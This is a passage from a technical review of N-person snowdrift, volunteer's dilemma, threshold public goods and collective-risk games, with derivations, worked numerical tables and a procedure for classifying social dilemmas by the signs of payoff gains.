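| 100 | 0.0126 | 1.26 | 28% | 0.71 | 0.995 |

As the group size n grows, the share of cooperators falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, while their average number hardly changes. The job goes undone more often, but the average payoff rises slightly because the same total cost is spread over more people. The optimal payoff rises faster, so larger groups fall further short of it. These results assume that the benefit to each person and the total cost of the job don't depend on group size, so a case where more drivers have a longer road to clear would need a different calculation.

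For large groups, Zheng and colleagues offer the approximation

x* ≈ 2(1−ρ)/((n−1)(2−ρ)).

The formula has the correct 1/n scaling, but its coefficient is usually too small. With 100 players and ρ = 0.5, it gives 0.0067, about half the true value. It comes from expanding the equilibrium equation in powers of x and dropping the terms beyond x². The dropped terms contain higher powers of nx, which does not shrink as the group grows. They are negligible only if nx* is small, which requires ρ to be close to 1. Fontanari and Santos point out this restriction and give the correct limit.

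To derive the limit, write x = a/n and let n grow while a stays fixed. Then (1−x)^n and (1−x)^(n−1) both approach e^(−a), and the equilibrium equation becomes

(ρ + a)e^(−a) = ρ.

The solution a is the average number of workers in a very large group, and e^(−a) is the probability that there are none.

| Cost-to-benefit ratio, ρ | Limit of nx* | Limit according to the approximation | Very large groups where nobody works |
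|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.66 | 0.89 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.67 | 28% |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 65% |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90% |

The error affects the shortcut formula but not the exact equation or the simulations. Anyone who needs a number for a particular group can solve the exact equation numerically.

Weesie and Franzen analysed the same payoffs in 1998 and found the same limit, although Zheng and colleagues later presented their game as original. Weesie and Franzen also proved that the job becomes less likely to get done with every increase in group size. Even in groups so large that each helper's share of the cost could be tiny, there are some in which nobody helps.

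### The volunteer's dilemma: everyone who helps pays in full

Weesie and Franzen started from an older game that Diekmann (1985) used in *Volunteer's Dilemma* to study situations where one volunteer can provide something for everybody. The benefit works as in the snowdrift game, but every volunteer bears the full cost c. When five witnesses each phone the police about the same crime, the other calls don't reduce anyone's effort.

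The gains are now G_0 = b − c and G_k = −c for every k from 1 upwards. A volunteer earns b − c for certain, and a defector earns b unless all co-players defect. The two are equal when b(1−x)^(n−1) = c, which gives

x* = 1 − ρ^(1/(n−1)).

With five players and ρ = 0.5, x* is about 0.16, compared with 0.26 when workers share the cost. The proportion of groups in which nobody volunteers is ρ^(n/(n−1)), which is 42% here and approaches 50% as the group grows. Diekmann links this kind of failure to the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968.

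The equilibrium is also poor for the players. Volunteers earn b − c whatever the others do, and defectors must earn the same on average, so everyone's expected payoff is b − c, or 0.5 in the example. A player could guarantee that amount by volunteering. Weesie and Franzen mention John Harsanyi's argument that rational players should therefore volunteer with certainty. If everyone did so, though, any single player could earn 1 instead of 0.5 by not volunteering. Diekmann concluded that the question of which strategy is rational has a definite answer only if the players can communicate freely.

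With cost sharing, the equilibrium payoff of 0.70 is clearly above the guaranteed 0.5. Weesie and Franzen thought this might give players a stronger reason to follow the equilibrium.

The social optimum also changes, because extra volunteers now waste resources. If everyone volunteers with probability x, the average payoff is b[1 − (1−x)^n] − cx. This is highest at x = 1 − (ρ/n)^(1/(n−1)), which in the example is about 0.44 and gives a payoff of 0.72. Full cooperation would give only 0.5, no better than the equilibrium. Using the wrong cost rule therefore gives the wrong policy target as well as the wrong prediction.

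The shared-cost rule fits only when helpers reduce each other's burden. Weesie and Franzen suggest that this happens when several bystanders protect a victim, since each is then less likely to get hurt, and when people turn up to clean and paint a community centre. They also consider restaurant guests who object to a smoker and feel less embarrassed if others complain too.

Helpers can divide a cost equally or draw lots for who bears all of it. A player who joins k other volunteers bears an average cost of c/(k+1) either way, so the choice doesn't matter to people who care only about average payoffs. Weesie and Franzen showed that people who dislike risk volunteer more often when the cost is divided, because a lottery might leave them with all of it, while people who like risk volunteer more often under the lottery.

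The cost per volunteer can also fall faster than it does under equal division. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), it decreases exponentially with the number of volunteers, and larger groups can then be more likely to have at least one volunteer, provided the cost is low enough. Suppose b = 1 and each of k volunteers bears a cost of 0.2^k. One volunteer bears 0.2, while two bear 0.04 each, for a lower total of 0.08. At equilibrium, a pair fails about 0.23% of the time and a very large group about 0.03%. With equal division of a fixed cost of 0.2, failure rises from 1.2% in pairs to 7% in very large groups. Whether larger groups fail more often therefore depends on how much each additional volunteer reduces the others' costs.

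### When people are sometimes alone

All the results so far are for groups of a fixed size. Fontanari and Santos let group size vary by borrowing a sociological model of casual groups, such as people chatting on a pavement. Lone individuals join groups, and members leave to become lone individuals. Players move between groups much faster than they change strategy, so each player's payoff is an average over groups of many sizes.

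The main effect comes from the time people spend alone, because a lone cooperator clears the road and earns b − c, while a lone defector stays stuck and earns nothing. If people are alone often enough, defectors can die out, which is impossible when every group has at least two members.

To find the condition, suppose nearly everyone cooperates, and let p_N be the proportion of groups with N members. A rare defector earns b except when alone, and a cooperator earns b − c/N. Cooperators therefore do better if

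ρ < p_1 / Σ(p_N/N).

If half the groups are lone individuals and half are pairs, the right-hand side is 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds. Defectors then disappear at ρ = 0.5, whereas a third of players would defect if they always met in pairs.

Fontanari and Santos also found that if larger groups attract newcomers in proportion to their size, full cooperation is stable for ρ below 6/π², about 0.61, even as the average group size grows without limit. This figure comes from averaging over groups, so a lone individual counts as much as a crowd of fifty. Fontanari and Santos also report the result of averaging over individuals, which gives larger groups more weight. The critical value of ρ is then p_1, the proportion of groups that consist of one person, and it falls to zero as the average group size grows. Averaging over individuals seems more natural for people who are already in groups, so it is safer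 to rely on the general point that time spent alone favours cooperators than on the figure of 0.61.

### A different game with the same name

Biologists also use the name "snowdrift game" for a model in which players choose how much to invest. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, define it for n players by the payoff

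B(total investment of the group) − C(own investment).

Here the benefit B is a function of everyone's total investment, and the cost C is a function of the player's own investment. No single contribution completes the job, and players don't share each other's costs. As in the game above, investors benefit from their own investment, so investing can be worthwhile when others invest little.

In a very large population where everyone invests X, evolution can come to rest only where B′(nX) = C′(X), so that investing a little more brings the investor as much as it costs. If B″(nX) − C″(X) is also negative, mutants that invest slightly more or less can't invade. Suppose five players have the benefit function B(t) = 2√t and each unit invested costs 1. The rest point is then X = 0.2, where each player earns 1.8. If each invested 5 units, each would earn 5.

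The rest point can also be unstable in a way that is impossible in the game with two fixed actions. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, found that populations in which everyone starts with the same investment often split into high and low investors. In terms of Molina and Earn's payoffs, a population evolves towards a rest point if nB″ − C″ is negative there, but mutants on both sides can invade if B″ − C″ is positive. Both conditions can hold if the cost of an extra unit falls faster than its benefit, but less than n times as fast. The continuous model can explain where cooperators and defectors come from, while the model of Zheng and colleagues takes the two types as given, so results from one don't automatically apply to the other.

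### When one worker is not enough

One driver may not be able to clear the road before more snow falls. Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, therefore added a threshold θ, the smallest number of cooperators that produces the benefit. Their examples include building sandbag levees against a flood and an Amish community building a church. Once enough people are helping, each additional helper reduces every helper's share of the work.

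In a group with i cooperators, the payoffs are:

| | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than θ cooperators | −c/θ | 0 |
| At least θ cooperators | b − c/i | b |

Below the threshold, each cooperator does as much work as in the smallest successful group, but no one benefits. Souza and colleagues note that the overall pattern stays the same if unsuccessful cooperators instead pay c/i or a fixed fraction of c. But each cooperator's cost must fall as more people join a successful group. If it stays fixed, the game is the threshold public goods game of the next section.

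A player gains by switching to cooperation only if exactly θ−1 co-players cooperate. Such a player is pivotal, meaning that their contribution decides whether the group succeeds. The gains are

G_k = −c/θ for k < θ−1,

G_(θ−1) = b − c/θ,

G_k = −c/(k+1) for k ≥ θ.

With five players, a threshold of θ = 3, a benefit of b = 1 and a total cost of c = 0.5, the payoff gain from cooperating rather than defecting is −0.167, −0.167, 0.833, −0.125 and −0.1 when 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the other players cooperate. The sign changes twice, so there can be two interior rest points. When cooperators are rare, most of them are in groups that miss the threshold, and cooperation declines. When they are somewhat more common, one more cooperator is often enough what a group needs to reach the threshold, and cooperation spreads. When they are very common, most groups would reach the threshold without another cooperator,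 and defectors do better again.

In this example, the average gain crosses zero at an unstable point, x ≈ 0.21, and a stable one, x ≈ 0.83. A population that starts with fewer than 21% cooperators ends up with none, and one that starts above 21% settles at about 83%.

Souza and colleagues proved that this picture holds for any threshold above 1 and below n, as long as the cost-to-benefit ratio is below a critical value. They couldn't solve for the rest points directly, so they found, for each x, the ratio ρ that would make it a rest point. This ratio is zero at x = 0, rises to a single peak and falls back to zero at x = 1. Any ρ below the peak therefore gives two rest points. At the peak they merge into one. Above it there are none, so cooperation always dies out.

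The next table applies this to groups of five. All columns except the last use ρ = 0.5.

| Threshold, θ | Unstable share of cooperators | Stable share of cooperators | Groups that fail at the stable share | Average payoff there | Critical ratio c/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.26 | 22% | 0.70b | 1 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 9% | 0.81b | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 4% | 0.86b | 1.24 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.7% | 0.89b | 1.81 |
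| 5 | 0.56 | 1 | 0% | 0.90b | 5 |

With a higher threshold, the population does better if it reaches the stable mixture, but it needs more cooperators to get there. A few cooperators can spread through a population of defectors only when θ = 1, because with any higher threshold they are nearly always in groups with too few cooperators. When θ = 5, the game is a stag hunt.

The last column shows that cooperation can survive even when the job costs more than any one person would gain from it. With θ = 4, no cooperator bears more than a quarter of the cost, so a pivotal player gains from working as long as c is below 4b. The critical ratio is lower, at 1.81, because cooperators aren't always pivotal and their work is sometimes wasted. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 slightly lowers the critical ratio, because the risk of wasted work outweighs the smaller share of the cost. These figures assume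 that c, the cost of the whole job, stays the same as the threshold rises. If a higher threshold means a bigger job, as with a higher levee, c rises too, and the advantage of sharing it among more people may disappear.

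## The threshold public goods game: nothing is gained until enough contribute

A project can need several helpers without getting any cheaper for each of them as more join. If every contributor pays the same cost c however many others contribute, the snowdrift game with a threshold becomes the threshold public goods game. All members of the group receive b if at least θ of them contribute, and otherwise nobody receives anything. Contributors to a failed project get no refund. For a player with k contributing co-players, the payoffs are

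C_k = −c if k < θ−1, and b − c if k ≥ θ−1,

D_k = 0 if k < θ, and b if k ≥ θ.

In the group of five, let b = 1, c = 0.2 and θ = 3, so that the cost-to-benefit ratio ρ is 0.2:

| Contributing co-players, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, C_k | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Defect, D_k | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from switching, G_k | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

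As in the shared-cost version, contributing raises a player's own payoff only if the player is pivotal, which in this example means that exactly two co-players contribute. In general, G_(θ−1) = b − c and all other gains are −c.

A fourth contribution wastes 0.2, so the group does best when exactly three players contribute, and the five then earn 4.4 in total. This is an equilibrium, because each of the three is needed to reach the threshold and either of the other two would lose 0.2 by contributing. But there are ten ways to choose the three, and everybody would rather be one of the two who don't contribute. Nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, since one player can't reach the threshold alone.

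Political scientists and economists studied such problems before evolutionary biologists did. Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward wrote about "lumpy" public goods in 1982. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, credit them with the example "three in a boat, two must row". A passenger has a reason to row if one of the other two is rowing, but not if both are. In 1983 Alphons van de Kragt, John Orbell and Robyn Dawes studied the "minimal contributing set", a set of contributors just large enough to provide the good. In 1984 Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal published a strategic analysis of participation in "discrete" public goods. Feige (2016), in *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games*, places the 1983 and 1984 papers in the first wave of research on these games, which economists also call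 step-level or provision-point games.

### Two rest points and a critical mass

In a large, well-mixed population where a share x contributes, a player is pivotal if exactly θ−1 of the n−1 co-players contribute. The player gains b in that case and pays c in every case, so the average gain from switching is

g(x) = b C(n−1, θ−1) x^(θ−1) (1−x)^(n−θ) − c.

Setting this to zero and dividing by b gives the condition for an interior rest point:

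C(n−1, θ−1) x^(θ−1) (1−x)^(n−θ) = ρ.

The left-hand side is the probability of being pivotal. Contributing spreads where this probability is above ρ and declines where it is below.

With five players and a threshold of three, the condition is 6x²(1−x)² = ρ. Taking the square root of both sides gives a quadratic equation, x(1−x) = √(ρ/6), whose solutions for ρ = 0.2 are about 0.24 and 0.76. If 20% of the population contributes, a player is pivotal about 15% of the time, which is not often enough to justify a cost of 0.2. If 50% contribute, a player is pivotal 37.5% of the time, and contributing is worthwhile. If 90% contribute, the probability falls to about 5%, and contributing is again not worthwhile. The rest point at 0.24 is therefore unstable, and the one at 0.76 is stable.

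The unstable point is a critical mass. If less than 24% of the population contributes, contributing dies out. Above 24%, it spreads without outside help until it reaches 76%. The critical mass can be well below the share of contributors that a single group needs to succeed. At 24%, a group has 1.2 contributors on average, and only 9% of groups reach the threshold of three. Contributing can still spread from there because a player is pivotal one time in five.

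At the stable point, 9% of groups fail and players earn 0.75 on average. The social optimum is at a higher x. A pivotal contribution gives b to each of the n members, so the average payoff keeps rising with x until the probability of being pivotal falls to ρ/n. In the example this happens at x ≈ 0.91, where the average payoff is 0.81, compared with 0.80 if everybody contributes. Peña and Nöldeke proved that full cooperation is never optimal in this game when θ is below n, because the last contribution costs c and adds nothing.

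To find the highest cost at which cooperation can survive, we need the maximum of the probability of being pivotal. The derivative of its logarithm is (θ−1)/x − (n−θ)/(1−x), which is zero at

x = (θ−1)/(n−1).

In the example, the probability of being pivotal is highest at x = 0.5, where it is 0.375. If ρ exceeds 0.375, players are never pivotal often enough, and contributing dies out from any starting point. As ρ rises towards 0.375, the two rest points move closer together, from 0.15 and 0.85 at ρ = 0.1 to 0.34 and 0.66 at ρ = 0.3, and they merge at 0.5 when ρ = 0.375.

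The general picture holds however the cost of contributing varies with the number of contributors, as long as there is always some cost. Peña and colleagues proved that, under this condition, any threshold strictly between 1 and n gives two interior rest points when costs are low and none when they are high.

The benefit can also rise gradually. Suppose one to five contributors produce benefits of 0.05, 0.25, 0.75, 0.95 and 1 for each member, so the third contribution adds the most but the others also add something. At a cost of 0.2, the rest points are 0.22 and 0.78, close to those of the sharp threshold, but the highest sustainable cost falls from 0.375 to 0.29. A step therefore approximates the critical mass well when costs are low, but it can overstate the highest sustainable cost.

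### Why an intermediate threshold can be the worst

When θ is 1 or n, one of the interior rest points disappears. With θ = 1, the game is the volunteer's dilemma of the previous section, which has a single stable mixture and no critical mass. With θ = n, the condition becomes x^(n−1) = ρ. Its only solution is unstable, so the population ends up with either everyone or no one contributing. Peña and Nöldeke call each case in between a "teamwork dilemma".

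The next table gives the rest points for groups of five at two levels of cost.

| Threshold, θ | Highest probability of being pivotal | ρ = 0.2: unstable and stable share | Average payoff at the stable share (ρ = 0.2) | ρ = 0.4: unstable and stable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none, 0.33 | 0.80b | none, 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.06, 0.55 | 0.76b | 0.18, 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.24, 0.76 | 0.75b | no cooperation |
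| 4 | 0.42 | 0.45, 0.94 | 0.78b | 0.68, 0.82 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.67, 1 | 0.80b | 0.80, 1 |

Cooperation does not always become harder when a project needs more contributors, as De Jaegher (2020) showed in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*. At ρ = 0.4, cooperation can persist if the threshold is two or four, but not if it is three. At ρ = 0.5, it can persist only if the project needs just one contributor or all five.

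This is because most groups have similar numbers of contributors when hardly anyone or nearly everyone in the population contributes, so players can often be pivotal if the threshold is near that number. When half the population contributes, the numbers vary most, and any particular number is less likely. De Jaegher compares this with drawing balls from an urn, where one is more likely to draw exactly the expected number of white balls if the urn contains very few or very many of them.

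The difference grows with group size. With 101 players and a threshold of 51, nobody is pivotal more than 8% of the time, so cooperation requires ρ below 0.08. With a threshold of 2 or of n−1, the limit on ρ never falls below 1/e (about 0.37), however large the group is.

This seems to conflict with the shared-cost game of Souza and colleagues, where the critical cost mostly rose with the threshold, only because their c is the cost of the whole job. Dividing their critical ratios for groups of five by the threshold gives the cost per person in a group that just succeeds. These figures are 1, 0.48, 0.41, 0.45 and 1, so the lowest is again in the middle.

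De Jaegher connects the result to the idea, dating back at least to Kropotkin, that harsh conditions promote cooperation. If predators have to hunt larger prey, more of them must take part, and each may then be more likely to decide the outcome.

A high threshold makes a cooperative outcome possible, but it doesn't help a population reach that outcome. With ρ = 0.5 and a threshold of five, contributing spreads only if more than 84% of the population already contributes. De Jaegher measures the chance that cooperation evolves by the share of starting points that lead to it, which is 16% here. This measure treats all starting points as equally likely, although contributors may well be rare at first.

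For low costs, the effect of the threshold depends on the measure. At ρ = 0.2, the stable share of contributors and the critical mass both rise steadily with the threshold, while the average payoff is lowest at intermediate thresholds. De Jaegher also notes that in simulations on networks, cooperation has been highest at intermediate thresholds, the opposite of the main result.

Cooperation can also collapse when the cost is normally somewhat below the limit, if it rises temporarily. With a threshold of three and ρ = 0.36, the share of contributors has rest points at 43% and 57%. If a higher cost raises ρ to 0.4 for a while, the share falls from 57%. Once it is below 43%, it keeps falling even if the cost returns to its old level. De Jaegher calls this hysteresis, and it makes intermediate thresholds riskier than one would expect from the limit on ρ alone.

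If the group grows but the threshold stays the same, contributors are pivotal less often. For a threshold of three, the highest ρ that allows cooperation is 1 in a group of three, 0.44 in a group of four and 0.375 in a group of five, and it approaches 0.27 in very large groups. De Jaegher points out that this agrees with Mancur Olson's conjecture that larger groups cooperate less. A larger group can still do better if its threshold rises faster than the group grows and approaches the size of the group.

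De Jaegher also predicts that cooperation by a few or by nearly everyone should be more common in nature than cooperation by about half the group. In groups of four, the volunteer's dilemma and the all-or-nothing game each make up 25% of the possible combinations of threshold and cost. Games with both interior rest points make up 22%, and games without cooperation make up 28%. These percentages assume that all thresholds and all values of ρ between 0 and 1 are equally common. De Jaegher acknowledges that nobody has systematically compared the prediction with real cases.

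### A return that keeps growing above the threshold

In the base version, contributions beyond the threshold add nothing. That doesn't fit the lionesses of Etosha National Park in Namibia, which Pacheco and colleagues use as an example. Two lionesses attack a herd from the sides and drive it towards one or two others waiting in the centre. The hunt fails with two lionesses, works with three and works better with four.

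Pacheco and colleagues therefore combine a threshold with the linear game. Once θ players contribute, the group multiplies all contributions by r and shares the result equally. Below the threshold, the contributions are lost:

D_k = rck/n if k ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise,

C_k = rc(k+1)/n − c if k ≥ θ−1, and −c otherwise.

The gains from switching are −c below k = θ−1, rcθ/n − c at k = θ−1, and rc/n − c above it. A pivotal player releases the return on all θ contributions, while someone who joins a group that would succeed anyway adds only the return on their own. The average gain is

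g(x) = −c[1 − (r/n)R(x)],

where R(x) is θ times the probability that exactly θ−1 co-players contribute, plus the probability that at least θ do. R(x) rises from 0 to a peak at x = θ/n and then falls to 1 at x = 1. Cooperation can survive only if r exceeds n/R(θ/n). A reader who wants to calculate this limit should use the proof in the supplement by Pacheco and colleagues, because the main article gives the critical value of r/n as R(θ/n) instead of 1/R(θ/n).

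For five players and a threshold of three, the peak of R is about 1.51 and the limit is r = 3.31. There are three cases:

| Multiplication factor | Example | Unstable share | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r below 3.31 | r = 3 | none | nobody contributes |
| r between 3.31 and 5 | r = 4 | 0.41 | nobody contributes, or 82% do |
| r above 5 | r = 6 | 0.29 | nobody contributes, or everybody does |

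Compared with the linear game, the threshold can help the population when r = 4 but harms it when r = 6. With r = 4, contributing dies out in the linear game. The threshold removes the return in groups with one or two contributors and leaves all other payoffs unchanged, yet the population can do better because the third contribution now brings the contributor 2.4c instead of 0.8c. With r = 6, everyone would end up contributing in the linear game, whatever the starting point, but with the threshold the population first has to get past 29% contributors.

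Full cooperation is now the social optimum, because every contribution above the threshold adds (r−1)c to the group's total. At r = 4, players in the stable mixture earn about 2.4c each, compared with 3c if everyone contributed.

Pacheco and colleagues call all these games n-person stag hunts. When θ is below n, though, a game has the two outcomes of the two-player stag hunt, where either everyone contributes or no one does, only if r is above n. The results above are for infinite populations, and Pacheco and colleagues found that small populations can behave differently.

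### Refunds and rebates

Contributors in the base version risk paying for a project that fails. With a full refund, they pay only if the group reaches the threshold, so a contribution to a failed project costs them nothing:

C_k = 0 if k < θ−1, and b − c if k ≥ θ−1.

The defectors' payoffs stay the same. The gains from switching are 0 below k = θ−1, b − c at k = θ−1 and −c above it. For thresholds below n, the sign changes once, from positive to negative, so there is one stable mixture and no critical mass. Peña and colleagues use this argument to give a short proof of results that Felix Höffler and Florian Herold had obtained in economics. When all n players are needed, no gain is negative, and full cooperation becomes the only stable outcome.

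A partial refund returns a fraction s of the contribution when the project fails, so the contributor loses (1−s)c. A rebate applies when the group collects more than it needs. If i players contribute and the group returns the surplus to them in equal parts, each pays θc/i instead of c. These are the payoffs of the threshold game with shared cost, where θc is the cost of the whole job.

Herold also studied a rule under which contributors pay only if the project fails, just as rebels might be punished only if their uprising fails. The next table compares all these rules for the running example, with n = 5, θ = 3, b = 1 and c = 0.2.

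| Rule | Gains for k = 0 to 4 | Unstable interior share | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | −0.2, −0.2, 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.24 | 0 and 0.76 |
| Half refunded after failure | −0.1, −0.1, 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.16 | 0 and 0.76 |
| All refunded after failure | 0, 0, 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 | none | 0.77 |
| Surplus returned after success | −0.2, −0.2, 0.8, −0.15, −0.12 | 0.24 | 0 and 0.81 |
| Payment only after failure | −0.2, −0.2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.21 | 0 and 1 |

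Refunds mainly affect whether cooperation gets started, while rebates mainly affect how far it then spreads. A full refund hardly changes the stable share in this example, but it removes the need for a critical mass and allows cooperation at higher costs. With ρ = 0.5, contributing dies out without a refund, but with a full refund the population settles at about 54% contributors, and 57% of groups succeed.

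However, cooperation starts very slowly under a full refund. When contributors are rare, they almost never meet two others, so they earn almost the same as defectors. At x = 0.01, the average gain from contributing is about 0.0005. A small loss that nobody refunds, such as the time spent signing up, is enough to bring back a critical mass. If signing up for a project that fails lowers a contributor's payoff by 0.01, the critical mass is about 5%.

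### Avoiding a loss: the collective-risk game

In some cases contributors are trying to prevent a disaster, such as dangerous climate change. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, give every player an endowment E. Contributors pay a fraction f of it. If fewer than θ players contribute, everyone risks losing their endowment with probability p. (Santos and Pacheco write b for the endowment, c for the fraction and r for the risk.) The payoffs are

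D_k = E if k ≥ θ, and (1−p)E otherwise,

C_k = E − fE if k ≥ θ−1, and (1−p)E − fE otherwise.

A pivotal player pays fE to avoid an expected loss of pE, so their gain from switching to contributing is (p−f)E. For any other player, contributing doesn't change the expected loss, so the gain is −fE. These gains match those in the base version with b = pE and c = fE, so the rest points are the same once we replace ρ with f/p, the cost-to-risk ratio.

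With five players, a threshold of three, E = 1 and a contribution of a tenth of the endowment, the outcomes are:

| Risk, p | Cost-to-risk ratio, f/p | Unstable share | Stable share above it | Average payoff there | Average payoff if nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | none | none | – | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0 |

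In this example, cooperation becomes possible once the risk exceeds 0.1/0.375, or about 27%. Above that level, a higher risk lowers the critical mass and raises the stable share of contributors. A higher risk can also leave people better off. At a risk of 0.25, nobody contributes and players keep three quarters of their endowment on average. At a risk of 1, they keep 89% if the population gets past the critical mass, but lose everything if it doesn't.

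Santos and Pacheco found that when the cost-to-risk ratio is low, raising the threshold leads more people to contribute at the stable point but makes that point harder to reach. This matches the pattern in the base version at ρ = 0.2.

Santos and Pacheco's description of their model does not match their formula. They describe failure as the loss of players' *remaining* endowments, but in the formula a contributor who suffers the loss ends up with −fE, because the contribution is subtracted from an endowment that is already gone. If players can lose only what they have left, a contributor to a failed group expects (1−p)(1−f)E, so contributing lowers their expected payoff by only (1−p)fE. This has the same effect as a refund at rate p, because with probability p the player would have lost the contributed money anyway.

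At a risk of 0.5, the critical mass then falls from 0.24 to 0.16, as with the half refund above. At a risk of 1, it disappears, so a few contributors can start cooperation when disaster is certain. In the other version they cannot, although the stable share is about 85% in both.

The game formalises the setting of a climate experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, in which the risk was also fixed. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* argues that people's perception of risk should change as countries adopt and carry out policies, so its model lets risk and cooperation evolve together.

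### Contributions of any size

So far, players have chosen between a fixed contribution and nothing. Friends who pool money for a party can each give a different amount, and the party happens if the total is large enough. In Feige's version of the game, the group needs a total of T. A player who values the good at v and gives q receives, in addition to their endowment,

v − q if the total is at least T,

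−(1−s)q if it is not,

where s is again the fraction refunded after failure. Feige also allows a unit of contribution to cost some players more than others.

Suppose that five players each value the good at 1, that it costs T = 0.6 and that nobody can give more than 0.5. Every way of dividing the 0.6 among them is an equilibrium. For example, all five can give 0.12 each, three can give 0.2 each, or one can give 0.5 and another 0.1. Anyone who gave less would make the project fail, and anyone who gave more would waste money. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium. Feige regards the game as a coordination problem combined with a bargaining problem, since the players have to agree on whether to pay and on who pays how much.

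An equal division is an obvious solution when the players are identical. When they differ in how much a contribution costs them, equal contributions, equal payoffs and the lowest total cost can each require a different division.

A full refund makes contributing safer here too, but it doesn't remove the bad equilibria. If the total is so low that no single player could make up the difference, as when all five give 0.02, nobody can gain or lose by changing their contribution, so these equilibria are weak.

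The contribution size a modeller chooses also changes the critical mass. If contributors in the example give a fair share of 0.12, all five members must contribute. The game is then the all-or-nothing version with ρ = 0.12, and contributing spreads only above a critical mass of 59%. If contributors give 0.2, three are enough and the critical mass is 24%. These larger contributions protect a group against members who give nothing, but money is wasted when more than three people contribute.

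Cooperation may be less secure when the amounts contributed can evolve. In Deng and Chu's model (*Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games*, 2011), contributing the threshold value is an ESS only in a "fragile" sense, because a strategy of contributing nothing can still invade.

The results also change if players contribute one after another and can see earlier players' choices. In the game with fixed contributions and a threshold of three, the first two players can safely give nothing, because each of the last three will then be pivotal and will do best to contribute. Feige notes that universal non-contribution is no longer a credible equilibrium, but that those who move first have an advantage. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, spread the contributions over several stages,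 so players can give early to show they are willing to cooperate, or wait and make up any shortfall at the end.

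## Checking that a game is a social dilemma, and of which kind

Some combinations of the costs, refunds and benefits in the last three sections produce no social dilemma. Peña and Nöldeke worked out a procedure for identifying the combinations that do, using only the payoffs C_k and D_k.

### The procedure

The first step is to check that C really is cooperation. Peña and Nöldeke call an action cooperative if it meets two conditions:

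- Players earn more when everyone chooses C than when everyone chooses D, so C_(n−1) is greater than D_0.
- A player who switches from D to C never lowers a co-player's payoff and sometimes raises it. In a payoff table, this means that neither the row of C_k nor the row of D_k ever falls from left to right, and at least one of them rises somewhere.

The next step is to write down the gains from switching, G_0 to G_(n−1), and read their signs, skipping any zeros.

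| Signs from G_0 to G_(n−1) | Kind of game | Evolutionarily stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| All negative | Prisoner's dilemma | Nobody cooperates |
| Positive, then negative | Snowdrift game | One mixture |
| Negative, then positive | Stag hunt | Nobody cooperates, or everyone does |
| Negative, positive, negative | "Stagdrift" game | Nobody cooperates, and sometimes also a mixture |
| All positive | No dilemma | Everyone cooperates |

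The name "stagdrift" is Peña and Nöldeke's suggestion for games that combine features of the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. Applied to the group of five, the procedure gives a different result for each of the three standard games:

| Game | C_0 to C_4 | D_0 to D_4 | G_0 to G_4 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (c = 1, r = 3) | −0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 1.4, 2 | 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
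| Snowdrift (b = 1, c = 0.5) | 0.5, 0.75, 0.83, 0.875, 0.9 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, −0.25, −0.17, −0.125, −0.1 | Snowdrift game |
| Threshold (b = 1, c = 0.2, θ = 3) | −0.2, −0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | −0.2, −0.2, 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 | Stagdrift game |

Contributing is cooperative in all three games, since a player's payoff from either action never falls as more of the others contribute. The kind of social dilemma depends on the signs of the payoff differences between contributing and not contributing, not on the model's name. For example, the snowdrift game with a threshold of three is a stagdrift game.

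It isn't always obvious which action to label C. Suppose six people can each go to a bar or stay home. Going is worth 1 to each visitor if at most three people go, and 0 if more do. Staying home is worth 1/3. Going can spoil the evening for others, so staying home is the cooperative action. A player gains 1/3 by staying home if at most two of the others stay home, and loses 2/3 if three or more do, so this is a snowdrift game. If the bar is instead worth visiting only when at least four people come, going is the cooperative action, and the game is a stag hunt.

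Peña and Nöldeke define a social dilemma as a game with an ESS that is not the social optimum. They adapted this definition from Peter Kollock, who required "at least one deficient equilibrium". They proved that a game in which C is cooperative is a social dilemma exactly when the average gain g(x) is negative for some share x of cooperators. Such a game is therefore a social dilemma if the first or last gain in the list is negative, and it is not one if none of the gains are negative.

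### Why random groups cannot add sign changes

The signs are informative because g(x) cannot change sign more often than the list of gains does. In the snowdrift game, a player gains 0.5 by cooperating if all four co-players defect, and loses in every other case. As the share of cooperators rises, each of the other cases becomes more common relative to the case of four defectors. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the losses are 64% as large as the gain at 20% cooperators, equal to it at 26%, and more than five times as large at 50%. Since the losses keep growing relative to the gain, g(x) can cross zero only once.

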